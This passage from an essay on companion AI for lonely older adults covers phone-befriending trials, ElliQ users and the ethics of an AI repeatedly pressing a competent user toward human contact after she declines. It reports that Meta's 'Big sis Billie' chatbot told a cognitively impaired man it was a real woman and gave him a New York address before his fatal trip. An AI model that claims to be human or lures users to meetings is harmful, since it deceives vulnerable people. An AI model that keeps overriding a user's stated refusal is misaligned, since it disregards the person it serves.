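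The Tokyo trial found no change in older people's total contact, but it lasted only a month. An experiment in which long-term older users temporarily gave up their companion AI would be more informative. For ethical reasons, it should include only volunteers who could have the AI back at any time. It would need to record whom they contacted and why. Researchers could also offer some of them regular phone calls during the break, to separate the effect of losing the AI from the effect of having nobody in its place.

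### What human phone calls achieve

Trials of telephone calls provide the closest evidence on what a person could offer instead of a machine. The table compares the Texas trial by Kahlon and colleagues, the Spanish trial by Hernández-López and colleagues, and a much larger Hong Kong trial, described in *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults* (Kwok, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

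| Trial | People in the trial | Callers | Training | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 240, half of whom received calls | 16, mostly university students | Up to 2 hours | 2–5 a week for 4 weeks, about 10 minutes each |
| Hong Kong | 1,151, all assigned to receive calls | 148 volunteers aged 50–70 | 12 hours | 2 a week for 4 weeks, 30 minutes each |
| Spain | 119, of whom 65 received calls | 31 nursing students | 25 hours | 1 a week for 9 months, 30 minutes each |

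The Texas callers had no script. The researchers told them to learn from the people they rang by asking about whatever they brought up. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, the average fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among people who received calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who didn't. The effect was about half a standard deviation, roughly five times that of giving up ChatGPT. A second loneliness questionnaire showed a smaller difference that could be due to chance. The trial took place in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic may have made a friendly call unusually welcome.

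The calls did not raise participants' LSNS-6 scores, and the researchers had not expected them to. The human callers relieved loneliness without expanding participants' circles of friends and relatives, much as the robot did in Tokyo. Anyone who rejects companion AI solely because it comforts people without bringing them new relationships would have to reject these calls too. A better objection to companion AI is that a human caller is already another person in the older adult's life, and one who can get help. The Texas callers reported 34 concerns to the meal-delivery service, about things such as safety, food or money.

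The Hong Kong trial comes closer to testing whether pushing people toward human contact works. All the participants were lonely, poor and living alone, with no internet at home. Their average age was 77, and their average LSNS-6 scores were 7 to 8, where a score below 12 indicates isolation. One group had friendly chats. Another received calls based on behavioural activation, in which the caller helps someone choose goals, such as seeing more people, and plan activities to meet those goals. A third group learned mindfulness, which trains people to notice and accept what they feel.

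Friendly chat reduced average loneliness slightly at first, from 51.5 to 50.7 on the UCLA scale, but two months after the calls ended, the average was no longer significantly below its starting level. People who planned activities kept improving, and by then their loneliness had fallen about 2 points more than that of people who only chatted. Loneliness in the mindfulness group had fallen about 1.5 points more than in the chat group.

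Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* that after six months, activity planning had raised scores on the LSNS-6, a measure of social networks, by about 0.9 points more than chat had. This difference explained about 14% of activity planning's effect on loneliness. By twelve months, the advantage of either activity planning or mindfulness over chat in reducing loneliness had shrunk to about 0.7 points. They consider a fall of 2.86 points meaningful for an individual. But 61% of participants had dropped out by then, and Hong Kong lifted its pandemic restrictions during the trial, which made it easier for everyone to see people.

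These results offer modest support for a companion AI that helps willing users plan human contact, as ElliQ does with agreed goals. However, only 63% of the people assigned to activity planning completed at least six of the eight calls, compared with 77% of those assigned to friendly chat. Some people may just want to talk, and they could stop using an AI that turns every conversation into a plan. Mindfulness also helped, and it does not require anyone to arrange a visit, so pushing people toward contact may not be the only way to achieve a lasting benefit.

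Every group in the Hong Kong trial received calls, so the trial cannot show how much friendly chat achieved by itself. The Spanish trial included a group that received no calls, and the nine months of calls in that trial also improved participants' sense of having people to support them. None of the three trials compared human callers with an AI.

Phone calls made by people require many callers, but not necessarily much money. Each Texas caller looked after six to nine people for a stipend of $200, or about $27 per person called. At the frequency participants chose, each caller spent about 21 hours on the phone over four weeks, so the stipend came to less than $10 an hour, excluding training and programme staff. To serve 1,000 isolated people at once, a city would need about 130 callers on the Texas model, or at least 500 on the Spanish model, which allowed each student at most two people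 a year.

The callers may benefit too. *Evaluating a Phone-Based Support Program to Address Loneliness* (Perissinotto, Kotwal and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary interview results in which 77% of staff and volunteers felt more connected themselves. The Hong Kong researchers deliberately recruited lonely volunteers. This fits Li's idea that people need to give support as well as receive it, and suggests that some isolated older people might gain more from making calls than from receiving them.

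Researchers could run a fair test of companion AI using the waiting list of a befriending programme that has too few callers. They could give an AI to a random half of the people waiting and measure whether that half became less lonely than the rest. When human callers became available, the researchers could compare how many people in each group accepted one. If fewer people with an AI accepted, that would be direct evidence that companion AI displaces human contact among the people it is meant for.

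## Two people who live with a robot, and the argument over paternalism

Even if clear evidence showed that a companion AI displaces human contact, what it should do for a user who is happy with that would also depend on what she wants, how she came to want it and whether anyone may overrule her. Two ElliQ owners, both widowed and living alone, have talked to reporters about life with the robot.

### Anthony Niemiec and Jan Worrell

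Anthony Niemiec, who is 88, has lived alone in Beacon, New York, since his wife died a decade ago. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Forget Gen Z* that he has used a robot called ElliQ for about four years. It greets him in the morning, asks how he slept and sometimes suggests a workout. He mows his own lawn and trims his trees, and he uses the robot to play bingo online with hundreds of other older people. He says it is like having somebody living with him, though he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

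The article mentions no relatives or friends of Niemiec's apart from his late wife. He may have plenty, since the reporter was writing about a product, not his social life, so anyone who concluded that he needs more company would be guessing. It is also unclear whether his bingo counts as company, because he plays among hundreds of people but perhaps none of them would notice if he stopped.

Reporters have written much more about Jan Worrell's relationships. *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) describes Worrell, who is 85 and lives near the end of a remote peninsula in Washington State, where many of her neighbours live only part of the year. After her husband died, she sometimes went several days without seeing anyone. She has six children, 18 grandchildren and 21 great-grandchildren, but the nearest relative lives more than 100 miles away. Her family call often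 and visit for birthdays. They have gently suggested that she move to a care centre or closer to family, but she wants to stay in her house for the rest of her life.

When the robot arrived in 2023, Worrell insisted on calling it "it" and turned down its games and jokes. She later grew so attached to it that when a storm cut off her electricity, she worried more about the robot than about wind or flooding. She still drives to yoga and the shops every Wednesday. She had done yoga with the same women for a decade, but they had begun to stay and talk after class only in recent months. Her pharmacist hugs her, and she stops to wave at each neighbour on the way home.

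The robot also gives her a reason to invite people over. She told Spencer (2023), in *Chatty new AI-based companion robots*, that she uses it as an icebreaker with newcomers to town, and she invited the women from yoga to meet it. In Chinook Observer's *Elementary, my dear… Considering AI, bots and genealogy* (2026), a columnist who lives ten minutes away describes hearing about Saslow's story from a cousin in Austria, writing to Worrell and being invited over. The columnist and a neighbour spent a few hours with Worrell and the robot. That visit owed a lot to New York Times coverage, which most owners will not get.

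Worrell's social life seems to have grown while she had ElliQ, but we can't tell from her story whether the robot caused this. Spencer also reports that having the robot for company changed Worrell's mind about moving to assisted living. She kept the house and the view she loves, but gave up the chance of having other people down the corridor every day. She has stated her priorities so clearly that it would be hard to argue she chose wrongly.

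### A user who wants no more suggestions

Neither Niemiec nor Worrell has told these reporters that they prefer the robot to people, but others might. The columnist Steve Lopez writes about Audrey Mattlin, who at times seems more willing to talk to ElliQ than to Ken, her husband of 66 years.

The 82-year-old woman might tell her companion AI that she finds it better company than most people, and ask it to stop suggesting that she phone or meet anyone. She has full decision-making capacity, knows she is talking to a machine and is in no immediate danger. If the suggestions continue, the AI's maker is interfering with her choice for her own good, which is paternalism.

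Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which is interfering with a choice only when it is not informed or voluntary, from hard paternalism, which is interfering even when it is both. John Stuart Mill argued that a bystander may hold back a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Holding him back would be hard paternalism if he knew the danger and still wanted to cross. The woman seems to know what she is choosing, so pressing her would be hard paternalism unless something is wrong with her choice that isn't obvious.

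People who favour pressing her toward human contact can appeal to her health, the purpose of loneliness, how her preference came about and what she might want on reflection.

In the studies that Nakou and colleagues pooled, isolated older people died at a rate 35% higher than others. If 5 in every 100 women like her would otherwise die in a given year, a 35% increase would bring the number to just under 7. But this assumes that isolation causes the whole difference, which the genetic studies do not support. Suggestions would also have to lead to contact in order to reduce that risk. The activity planning in Hong Kong helped people who had agreed to take part, so it is not evidence that suggestions work on someone who has asked for them to stop.

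A proven risk would not be enough either. Doctors warn competent patients about smoking and then leave the decision to them. The health evidence is a good reason for the machine to tell her about the risk once, accurately, but not to repeat the warning every Friday.

### Loneliness as a signal

The psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad told Spencer that, just as hunger makes people look for food and thirst makes them look for water, the unpleasant feeling of loneliness "should motivate us to reconnect socially". A robot may make people feel that they have met this need when they haven't. She says it is unclear whether AI meets a need or is "just dampening the signal".

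If she is right, the woman's contentment proves little, because the woman would say she was happy whether the robot had met her need or only dulled it, just as someone who has taken a painkiller may say his ankle is fine.

ElliQ's defenders reply that many older people cannot respond to loneliness by finding company. Greg Olsen, who directs New York's Office for the Aging, told Spencer that he wished he could snap his fingers and make a person appear at the home of everyone who has no family or friends. According to Fortune (2023), his office's average client is a low-income woman of 83 with four to ten chronic conditions. Skuler of Intuition Robotics adds that some older people are housebound and that even those with strong ties are often alone. If nobody is available, loneliness only hurts, and the person loses nothing by having it relieved.

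This reply works for people who have nobody, but the owners in Spencer's article say they get plenty of human contact. One of them, Marie Broadbent, was 92, blind and in hospice care. She played the organ at two churches and had visitors every day, but missed having a voice to talk to after they left. For her, the robot filled hours when no visitor would have come. The signal argument applies best to people between these two cases, who could ring a daughter or an old friend but might not bother.

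Loneliness may be a less reliable signal to seek company than hunger is to eat. John Cacioppo, the psychologist who did most to develop the idea that loneliness evolved as a signal, also argued that lasting loneliness makes people more alert to rejection, which can lead them to avoid others. There is also little sign in the trials that the companions dampened the desire for human contact. Average human contact held steady over the month in Tokyo, and the much younger Replika users at first wanted company more than the control group did.

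Holt-Lunstad's argument is still the best reason to worry about the woman of 82, but it does not support repeated suggestions. If the machine has weakened a feeling that would have led her to phone someone, repeating a suggestion she has already rejected is a poor substitute. It would make more sense for the machine to talk less, for instance by staying quiet in the afternoons. That would be hard on people like Olsen's clients, who may have nothing else to fill the time.

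### Preferences that shrink to fit

Adaptive preferences are ones people form because their options are limited. The philosopher Jon Elster explained them using Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The 82-year-old woman may prefer the robot because her friends have died, the bus no longer runs and she cannot follow a conversation in a noisy room. If so, honouring her preference means accepting the circumstances that produced it.

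Some evidence suggests that this happens. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Designing with Tensions*, interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77 who used chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support. Several turned to AI late at night because they did not want to wake their friends. A 77-year-old woman had nobody to confide in and avoided complaining to her son because he would think she was nagging. A 75-year-old man said that as people get older they want to save face in front of friends and neighbours. Shi and colleagues conclude that many of these people used AI more because they had few alternatives than because they preferred it.

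*The reality of AI's promise to curb older adults' loneliness* (Mikhail, 2025) quotes a similar view from Brenda Lam, a 69-year-old retired banker in Singapore who has family and friends nearby. She uses a chatbot partly because she feels older people cannot rely too much on relatives and friends, who have their own lives.

But limited options affect almost everyone's preferences, and adapting to them can be sensible. A man who gives up marathons for crosswords after a hip replacement isn't deceiving himself when he says he enjoys crosswords. Psychologists who study socioemotional selectivity have also found that people who think they have little time left focus on their most rewarding relationships, so an 82-year-old with a small circle may have chosen it carefully. If a designer discounted every preference that old age had helped shape, hardly any of that person's wishes would count.

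When a person's preferences have shrunk, it is better to improve her options. A volunteer who offers to drive the woman to the choir gives her a new choice, which a machine can't do by repeatedly mentioning the choir. If she turns down the lift as well, that is fairly good evidence that she means what she says.

The robot may also have shaped her preference. Saslow reports that Intuition Robotics analysed more than 100 users' relationships with ElliQ and found that most confided in it as a close friend, a therapist or a life partner. Berlinger and colleagues quote ElliQ's ethics code, which refers openly to the AI's power to "drive human behavior change". A company that spent years making a product this appealing should not treat the user's attachment as if it had arisen independently. But pressing her toward human contact would use the same influence again. It would be more honest to reduce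 whatever in the design makes the robot hard to stop using.

### Wanting to want company

People can also disagree with their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's desires "second-order." For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. An isolated woman may feel like staying in while wishing she felt like going out.

Susan Tholen, the ElliQ owner in Fortune's 2022 article, seems to be in roughly this position. She has a history of depression and says she is "well aware that isolation is the enemy". The robot's reminders to socialise support something she already believes, even on days when she would rather not.

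This is a good argument for prompting Tholen but a poor one for prompting the woman of 82, who has said nothing like that. An outsider can claim that anybody secretly wants company, and the person cannot disprove it. A machine should act on such a wish only if the user has expressed it.

She could do so before a winter she expects to find hard, perhaps by telling the machine in October, "Nag me about the choir even if I grumble." If she then refuses in January, her two instructions conflict. The machine could remind her once of what she said and ask whether it still applies. If she says no, it should follow her January answer, because she is competent on both occasions and gave the later answer knowing how January feels.

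### Reasons to leave her alone

So far, nothing justifies more than telling her about the risks, checking what she wants and giving her better options. There are also positive reasons to respect her request.

One view is that she has made an informed choice about her own life, provided she knows that the machine does not miss her when she is away, that a company earns money from it and could withdraw it, and that friendships can lapse if she neglects them. She does not have to agree that any of this matters.

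Solitude can also be good in itself. People use it to read, pray, garden and remember the dead, and some have looked forward to it through decades of raising children or nursing a husband. WHO's estimates suggest that many isolated older people do not feel lonely. A user who talks to a machine all day has chosen company she can switch off, though that is not exactly solitude. Niemiec makes use of this option when he tells ElliQ to leave him alone.

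Repeating a suggestion after a refusal is also disrespectful, because it treats her answer as an obstacle rather than a decision. Mill would have allowed much of this, since he thought people may reason with, persuade and even entreat someone who risks harming only himself, as long as they do not compel him. But he had human persuaders in mind. A daughter who nags her mother gets tired of it, risks a quarrel and may change her mind after hearing the reply. A machine can make the same suggestion every day without tiring or risking a quarrel, and a woman who has already said no would have to refuse it every day.

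Her relationship with the robot adds to the pressure. According to The Robot Report, users see ElliQ as something between a therapist and a spouse. A suggestion from a confidant is harder to dismiss than a leaflet from the council, particularly if the user fears disappointing the robot.

Age stereotypes make pressing older people to see others look more reasonable than it is. Suppose a 40-year-old programmer works from home, sees few people and prefers online games to parties. Hardly anyone would want his games console to tell him to ring his sister after he had asked it to stop. A designer who would leave him alone but press the woman of 82 needs a reason other than her age. Her greater frailty could justify asking whether she can get help in an emergency, but not pressing her to go to the choir.

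Finally, suggestions can shift responsibility from public services to the lonely person. Even if the council has closed the day centre where her friends used to meet, the suggestion leaves her to find a solution. Nancy Berlinger, the bioethicist who later wrote about ElliQ's ethics code with its makers, told Mikhail she worried that having the right AI companions could become a reason not to invest in social support. Walter Boot, a psychologist at Weill Cornell Medicine, pointed out in the same article that human visitors notice when something in the house needs repair or the person looks ill.

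A regional nonprofit pays about $700 a year for Worrell's subscription. Buying a robot that recommends human contact does not provide that contact. At the Texas trial's rate of $27 per person for four weeks of phone calls, the same sum would cover callers' stipends for about two years, though not their training or supervision.

A good friend would still probably ask about the woman's request before agreeing to it, and would ask again if her sister died the following month. The objection is to pressing her after she has answered.

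### Is a robot's company worth wanting?

Some philosophers would say the problem is what she has chosen. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, made the best-known case against robot companions in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They argue that it is unethical to try to substitute "robot simulacra for genuine social interaction". They also expected economic pressure to turn robots into replacements for staff, so that older people would see fewer humans even if the robots only did chores. An isolated person may look forward to talking to the cleaner, and would lose that conversation if a robot vacuum replaced the cleaner.

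These two arguments are independent. The economic one is a prediction that researchers could test against records of care hours. The other concerns what a robot cannot give, so it would hold even if no carer lost any hours. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) develops this second argument by distinguishing how happy people feel from how well their lives are going. He argues that older people need respect and recognition from others, which a robot can only imitate. He accepts that human carers also often fail to provide these, but people recognise that as a moral failing.

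A story in Fortune (2026) shows what recognition adds to practical help. A mother collected free school supplies at an event run by church volunteers. The supplies helped, but she remembered that strangers had chosen to give up their time for her family, which made her feel that she mattered. A companion AI gives up nothing to spend time with someone, because it has nothing else it would rather do.

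Amanda and Noel Sharkey's *Granny and the robots* (2012) is more moderate. It raises six concerns about robot care: less human contact; feelings of objectification and loss of control; loss of privacy; loss of liberty; deception and infantilisation; and the question of when older people should be allowed to control robots. But it concludes that robots could improve older people's lives if society introduces them carefully. A companion AI that presses its user to see people may reduce the first problem, but it makes the loss of control and the infantilisation worse. In other work, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) weigh society's duty of care against individual rights and let the balance depend partly on a person's mental faculties, which favours the right to decide in the case of a competent woman of 82.

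The bioethicist Nancy Jecker defends robot company more directly in *You've got a friend in me* (2020), written during the pandemic, when many care homes had banned visitors. She relies on the capabilities approach, which holds that a society owes its members a basic level of certain abilities, including the ability to form attachments. She argues that when human company is lacking, a sociable robot can help older people exercise that ability, and withholding it may leave them with nothing. Sparrow cites the same approach, through the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of goods, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. They disagree about whether affection for something that cannot return it is a lesser form of attachment or only an imitation of it.

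John Danaher discussed the Sparrows' "carebot dystopia" in a 2017 essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, and later went further than Jecker. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that people cannot see into their human friends' minds either. They judge friendship by consistent behaviour over time, and a robot could in principle pass that test. The argument's weakness is that people care about behaviour partly as evidence of what a friend thinks and feels. A widow who learned that her best friend had been following a script would feel cheated, however consistent the friend had been.

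Deception is a harder charge to answer than ElliQ's makers suggest. The robot tells users that it is an AI, but it also talks as if it has feelings. On its first day with Worrell, it told her, "I was worried they'd deliver me to the wrong house!" Users may take this as a joke. But when another owner, Deanna Dezern, lost a friend, the robot said it would hug her if it had arms, and she burst into tears. "It was so what I needed," she told Spencer. Sparrow could reply that he is worried precisely because people can be comforted like this even if the robot feels no sympathy.

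Even if Sparrow is right that the woman of 82 is worse off than she feels, it doesn't follow that her machine should keep telling her so. His argument applies more strongly to a council that replaces visitors with robots than to a woman who likes her robot. He accepts that there is a case for robots when people have chosen them, but warns that other people's design decisions shape the choices available. In 2006, he and Linda Sparrow proposed that older people themselves should deliberate about whether they want robots in their care, and treated this as a test of whether using robots is ethical.

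### What older people say they want

Nobody seems to have held that deliberation on the scale the Sparrows had in mind, but researchers have asked older people narrower questions.

The interviews by Shi and colleagues come closest to addressing whether an AI should push people toward human contact. When participants told a chatbot about their troubles, it sometimes suggested that they turn to friends, family or other support. A woman of 58 who lived alone called this "a feeling of rejection". Others felt pushed away, and a man of 50 said it meant the AI was in control. A woman of 76 thought she would have a breakdown if AI were her only option and it told her it could no longer help.

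Participants were hurt when a chatbot redirected them before they had finished, as if the conversation were over. But most could accept suggestions phrased as invitations, and one proposed that the AI ask whether she wanted to go on sharing or stop. The 18 participants already used chatbots for emotional support, only six of them lived alone, and the suggestions were safety measures in general-purpose chatbots. A companion that mentions the choir over breakfast might provoke a milder reaction.

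An exchange in West Hawaii Today's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) follows the order these participants wanted. A user named Perez told ElliQ that she felt blue because her friends lived far away. The robot acknowledged the feeling and asked what she missed about seeing them. She said she would like to have coffee with them. It then mentioned that she could schedule virtual hangouts, but added that these might not be the same. The robot made the suggestion in response to something she had said, and the conversation could continue whether or not she accepted it.

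Other research examines what role a companion should have. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* (Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter, 2026) reports interviews with 13 older people in Britain who tried out assistive devices in a virtual-reality home. Alexa and a robotic cat fitted the role of a pet, which offers comfort. Humanoid robots fitted the role of a warden, which watches over people without any attachment. The paper also summarises an earlier study in which 20 people aged 65 to 90 preferred a robot to be a "tool" or "pet" rather than a "friend" or "assistant", because this protected their dignity and autonomy. A companion that insisted its owner go out more would be moving away from the role of pet and toward that of warden.

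Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports on a larger study from the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Researchers had 140 people aged 60 to 89 try Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon avatar, and then asked whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life. People were keener if they felt confident using it, found it genuine and felt that talking to it was a close, two-way exchange. Lam uses a later version of Ami Chat.

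The Asia Research News headline *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* goes further than the finding. People who found the chatbot more human-like were less inclined to use it once the researchers had accounted for how close the interaction felt, a condition the magazine leaves out. People who find a chatbot human-like may also feel closer to it, and feeling closer made participants more inclined to use it, so the two effects could cancel out. Participants also rated only one chatbot, rather than choosing between a human-like version and a plainer one.

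Ease of use, health and similar factors explained 26% of the differences in people's intention to use Ami Chat, and the social qualities explained another 27%. People who rated their health as worse were more interested, mainly those who had trouble concentrating or were less satisfied with life. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, the people who take up companion AI may be less able than average to resist a persistent one. But participants had only one session with the chatbot, and the published summaries include no question about whether it should encourage them to see other people. A maker could easily ask each new user that question.

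### Which kinds of pushing are acceptable

The 82-year-old woman has chosen to see few people and has chosen not to hear about it from her robot. She can ignore a suggestion that she see more people, so it leaves her first choice intact, but it overrides her second. Even a gentle reminder is therefore hard paternalism once she has asked for none. The table shows how this applies to each degree of pushing.

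| Degree | If she has expressed no wish | After she has asked for no suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Acceptable, though she may not learn of options she would like | What she asked for |
| Warm response | Acceptable | Acceptable, since it proposes nothing |
| Offer of help | Acceptable when she raises the subject | Only if she asks for help |
| Unprompted suggestion | A nudge; acceptable if rare and easy to turn off | Mild hard paternalism |
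| Insistence | Hard paternalism | Hard paternalism, and it breaks her trust |
| Acting without asking | Hard paternalism and a breach of confidence, unless she agreed beforehand | The same |

A nudge, in the sense popularized by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, steers people in a predictable direction without removing options or making them much harder to choose. Leaving contact suggestions switched on by default can be a nudge, as long as she can stop them with one sentence. Rationing the machine's company until she rings somebody is not a nudge, because it penalizes her for refusing. A remark such as "I'd be so happy if you called her" is not a nudge either. It plays on her affection for the machine and claims a feeling the machine probably does not have.

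Soft paternalism permits one check when she makes her request. The machine could ask, "Do you enjoy the quiet, or is it hard to arrange to see people?" If she says she can no longer hear her daughter on the phone, a hearing aid may solve the problem. If she says her son has told her not to bother people, her choice may not be fully voluntary. If she likes the quiet, the machine should accept that. Cognitive decline would change this, because she might be unable to give an informed answer.

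Philosophers who defend relational autonomy, such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, would look beyond this conversation, because they think people develop and keep the ability to run their own lives partly through relationships with others. Someone who speaks only to an agreeable machine may have nobody to tell her that she is being unfair to her daughter, or that her worries about being a burden are unfounded. This is a reason to care about her isolation even if she is content.

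But it is a poor reason to insist. Self-trust is one of the abilities that relationships are supposed to sustain, and a machine that keeps disputing her account of what she wants would undermine it. On the relational view, the people around her have more to do. Her daughter can ring without being prompted, and the council can run a bus. The machine can keep it easy for her to return to people, for example by telling her when her daughter has called and placing a call whenever she asks.

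Relatives may want more than this. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, discuss the tensions that a care robot can create between older people and their carers, including when the robot monitors the older person. A worried daughter might ask the maker to turn the suggestions back on. ElliQ's rule that the user must agree to a relative's goal is right here, and it should apply even if the daughter pays for the subscription.

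When she makes her request, the machine could offer to check with her once more, in six months. If she declines, she can still change her mind at any time, and the machine should tell her how.

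## Thongbue Wongbandue and users with cognitive decline

A competent user can tell a companion AI to stop suggesting phone calls and change her mind a month later, but a user with cognitive decline may forget giving the instruction or not realise that she is talking to a machine. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, an American with failing memory and concentration, died after setting out to meet a chatbot that had told him it was a real woman.

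### The invitation to New York

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, reconstructs the case from the family's account and the chat transcript. Wongbandue was 76 and lived with his wife, Linda, in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had been a chef until a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family say he never regained the focus he needed to cook, even at home. Apart from his wife and two children, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. Linda booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

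Meta, Facebook's owner, launched the original version of the chatbot, "Big sis Billie", in 2023 with the celebrity Kendall Jenner, presenting it as an older sister who gave advice. Meta withdrew that version within a year but left a variant running on Facebook Messenger.

Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo, and the chatbot soon began flirting. He addressed it as a sister at first and told it, in garbled messages, that he had had a stroke and was confused. He also seems to have been the first to suggest a visit, writing that it should come and see him in the United States. The chatbot said it had romantic feelings for him. When he replied that they should meet first, it proposed coming to New Jersey that weekend, and he offered to travel instead. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and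 then gave him a New York address and a door code.

On 25 March he packed a suitcase. Linda pointed out that he no longer knew anyone in the city, and suspected somebody planned to rob him. She put their daughter, Julie, on the phone, sent him on an errand, got him talking to the neighbours and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8.45 that evening he set off for the station at a jog.

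About half an hour later the tracker stopped near a university car park two miles away. He had fallen and was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors found he was brain-dead, and he died on 28 March after three days on life support. His family discovered the chats only the day after the fall.

Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. Its internal rules for chatbots, more than 200 pages long, did not forbid this or restrict invitations to meet in person. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic conversations with children but kept those allowing romantic role-play with adults. Four months after the death, Big sis Billie was still flirting, and it invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan.

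Most of the official reaction also concerned children. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley (2025) announced a Senate inquiry into whether Meta's chatbots exploited or deceived children, although the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that Hawley also asked for Meta's internal risk reports on in-person meetings. Reuters credits its wider series on Meta with prompting regulatory investigations and lawsuits around the world (Ax, 2026, *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations*). An age check would not have helped Wongbandue, and Robert Mahari of Stanford warned in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that policymakers might concentrate on age limits and neglect vulnerable adults.

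### What the chatbot caused

The transcript shows what the chatbot told him, and the death certificate gives the cause of death as "blunt force injuries of the neck". Explanations of why he travelled or why he fell are inferences, some stronger than others.

Wongbandue almost certainly left home because of the chatbot. He said he was visiting a friend in New York, the chatbot had given him an address there, and his family found no one else in his calls and texts whom he might have been visiting. It is less certain that an honest answer from the chatbot would have kept him at home, though Julie thinks it probably would have. His wife, daughter, son and the police all failed to dissuade him that day, which might suggest otherwise, but they didn't know whom he was going to meet and so couldn't tell him that she did not exist.

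The fall is the hardest part to explain. Wongbandue may have fallen because he was hurrying in the dark with a suitcase, but a man with his medical history could also have become dizzy. Horwitz mentions no witness to the fall.

Organisations that track harm from AI describe Wongbandue's death differently. The OECD incident monitor's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot to* (2025) states that use of the chatbot "directly led" to his death. AI Incident Database's *Big sis Billie* calls the conversations "linked to" his fatal fall. The second wording is safer, because "directly" leaves out his decision to travel and whatever made him fall. Still, without the chatbot's invitation he would probably not have been running for a train that night, and falling is a foreseeable risk for a confused man of 76.

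### A push toward nobody

Getting older people out of the house to seek company is an inadequate goal on its own, since Wongbandue's trip would have met it until he fell. The chatbot persuaded him to pack and travel to meet a woman who did not exist. He left behind real people, including his wife, who had spent the day trying to keep him safe.

Wongbandue could have fallen just as easily on his way to see a real friend. People accept the ordinary risks of going out because they expect something worthwhile when they arrive. Nobody was waiting for Wongbandue, so the trip was not worth any risk. The value of pushing someone toward human contact depends on what they will find when they get there.

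Big sis Billie was not designed for isolated older people, and a single death does not show how often chatbots cause such harm. But a companion AI could make a milder version of the same mistake without flirting or claiming to be human. During its development, the Korean service CareCall invited people to go hiking with it. A language model could also invent a choir rehearsal, or give the old address for one that moved last year. An 82-year-old woman might then take two buses in January and find the door locked.

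To prevent this, the maker could limit suggested outings to events that a person has recently checked. For a visit, the machine should confirm that the host expects the user. If the user tends to get lost, it should also consider whether she can manage the journey and whether anyone knows where she is going. It would often be better to offer a phone call or a lift from a volunteer.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

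Wongbandue's confusion does not by itself show that he was unable to decide where to go. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove otherwise.

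*Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, explains that someone may lack capacity for a complicated decision, such as whether to move into a care home, but still be able to make simpler ones. Suppose the 82-year-old woman is now 86 and has early dementia. The table applies the four tests to two questions her companion AI might ask.

| Test | "Shall I ring your daughter now?" | "May I send your daughter a weekly summary of our conversations?" |
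|---|---|---|
| Understand | She knows who her daughter is and what a phone call is | She has to grasp that the machine stores what she says and that her daughter will read about it |
| Retain | She needs to remember the question for a few seconds | She has to keep several facts in mind while she thinks about them |
| Use or weigh | She considers whether she feels like talking | She compares her daughter's reassurance with her own loss of privacy |
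| Communicate | She can nod | She can nod |

She may pass all four tests for the call but fail the second or third for the summary. A setting that labeled her either "competent" or "impaired" would be wrong for one of these decisions.

According to Mind, friends and relatives can judge capacity for everyday decisions, while harder ones may need a health professional. A companion AI is not a friend, relative or health professional. It may notice that a user has asked the same question four times, but she could be tired, hard of hearing or unhappy with the answer. Repetition is a reason to explain more simply or involve someone she trusts, but it doesn't justify taking the decision away from her.

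In Wongbandue's case, the first test shows a problem that had little to do with his cognitive decline. The most important fact about the trip was that Billie was a computer program, but it had told him it was a real person. Even a man with a perfect memory would not have been making an informed choice. Wongbandue was like the man in Mill's example who steps onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, so soft paternalism would have justified stopping him long enough to tell him the truth.

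### When the user forgets the label

Meta put a notice at the top of the chat saying that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the chatbot's name in small type, while a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, appeared beside its picture. Its messages were in the same inbox as those from Wongbandue's family and his friends in Thailand.

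The "AI" label would have been little help even to someone with a good memory if they didn't know what "AI" meant. When Julie told her mother that Billie was an AI, Linda, a retired nurse, replied, "It's a what?"

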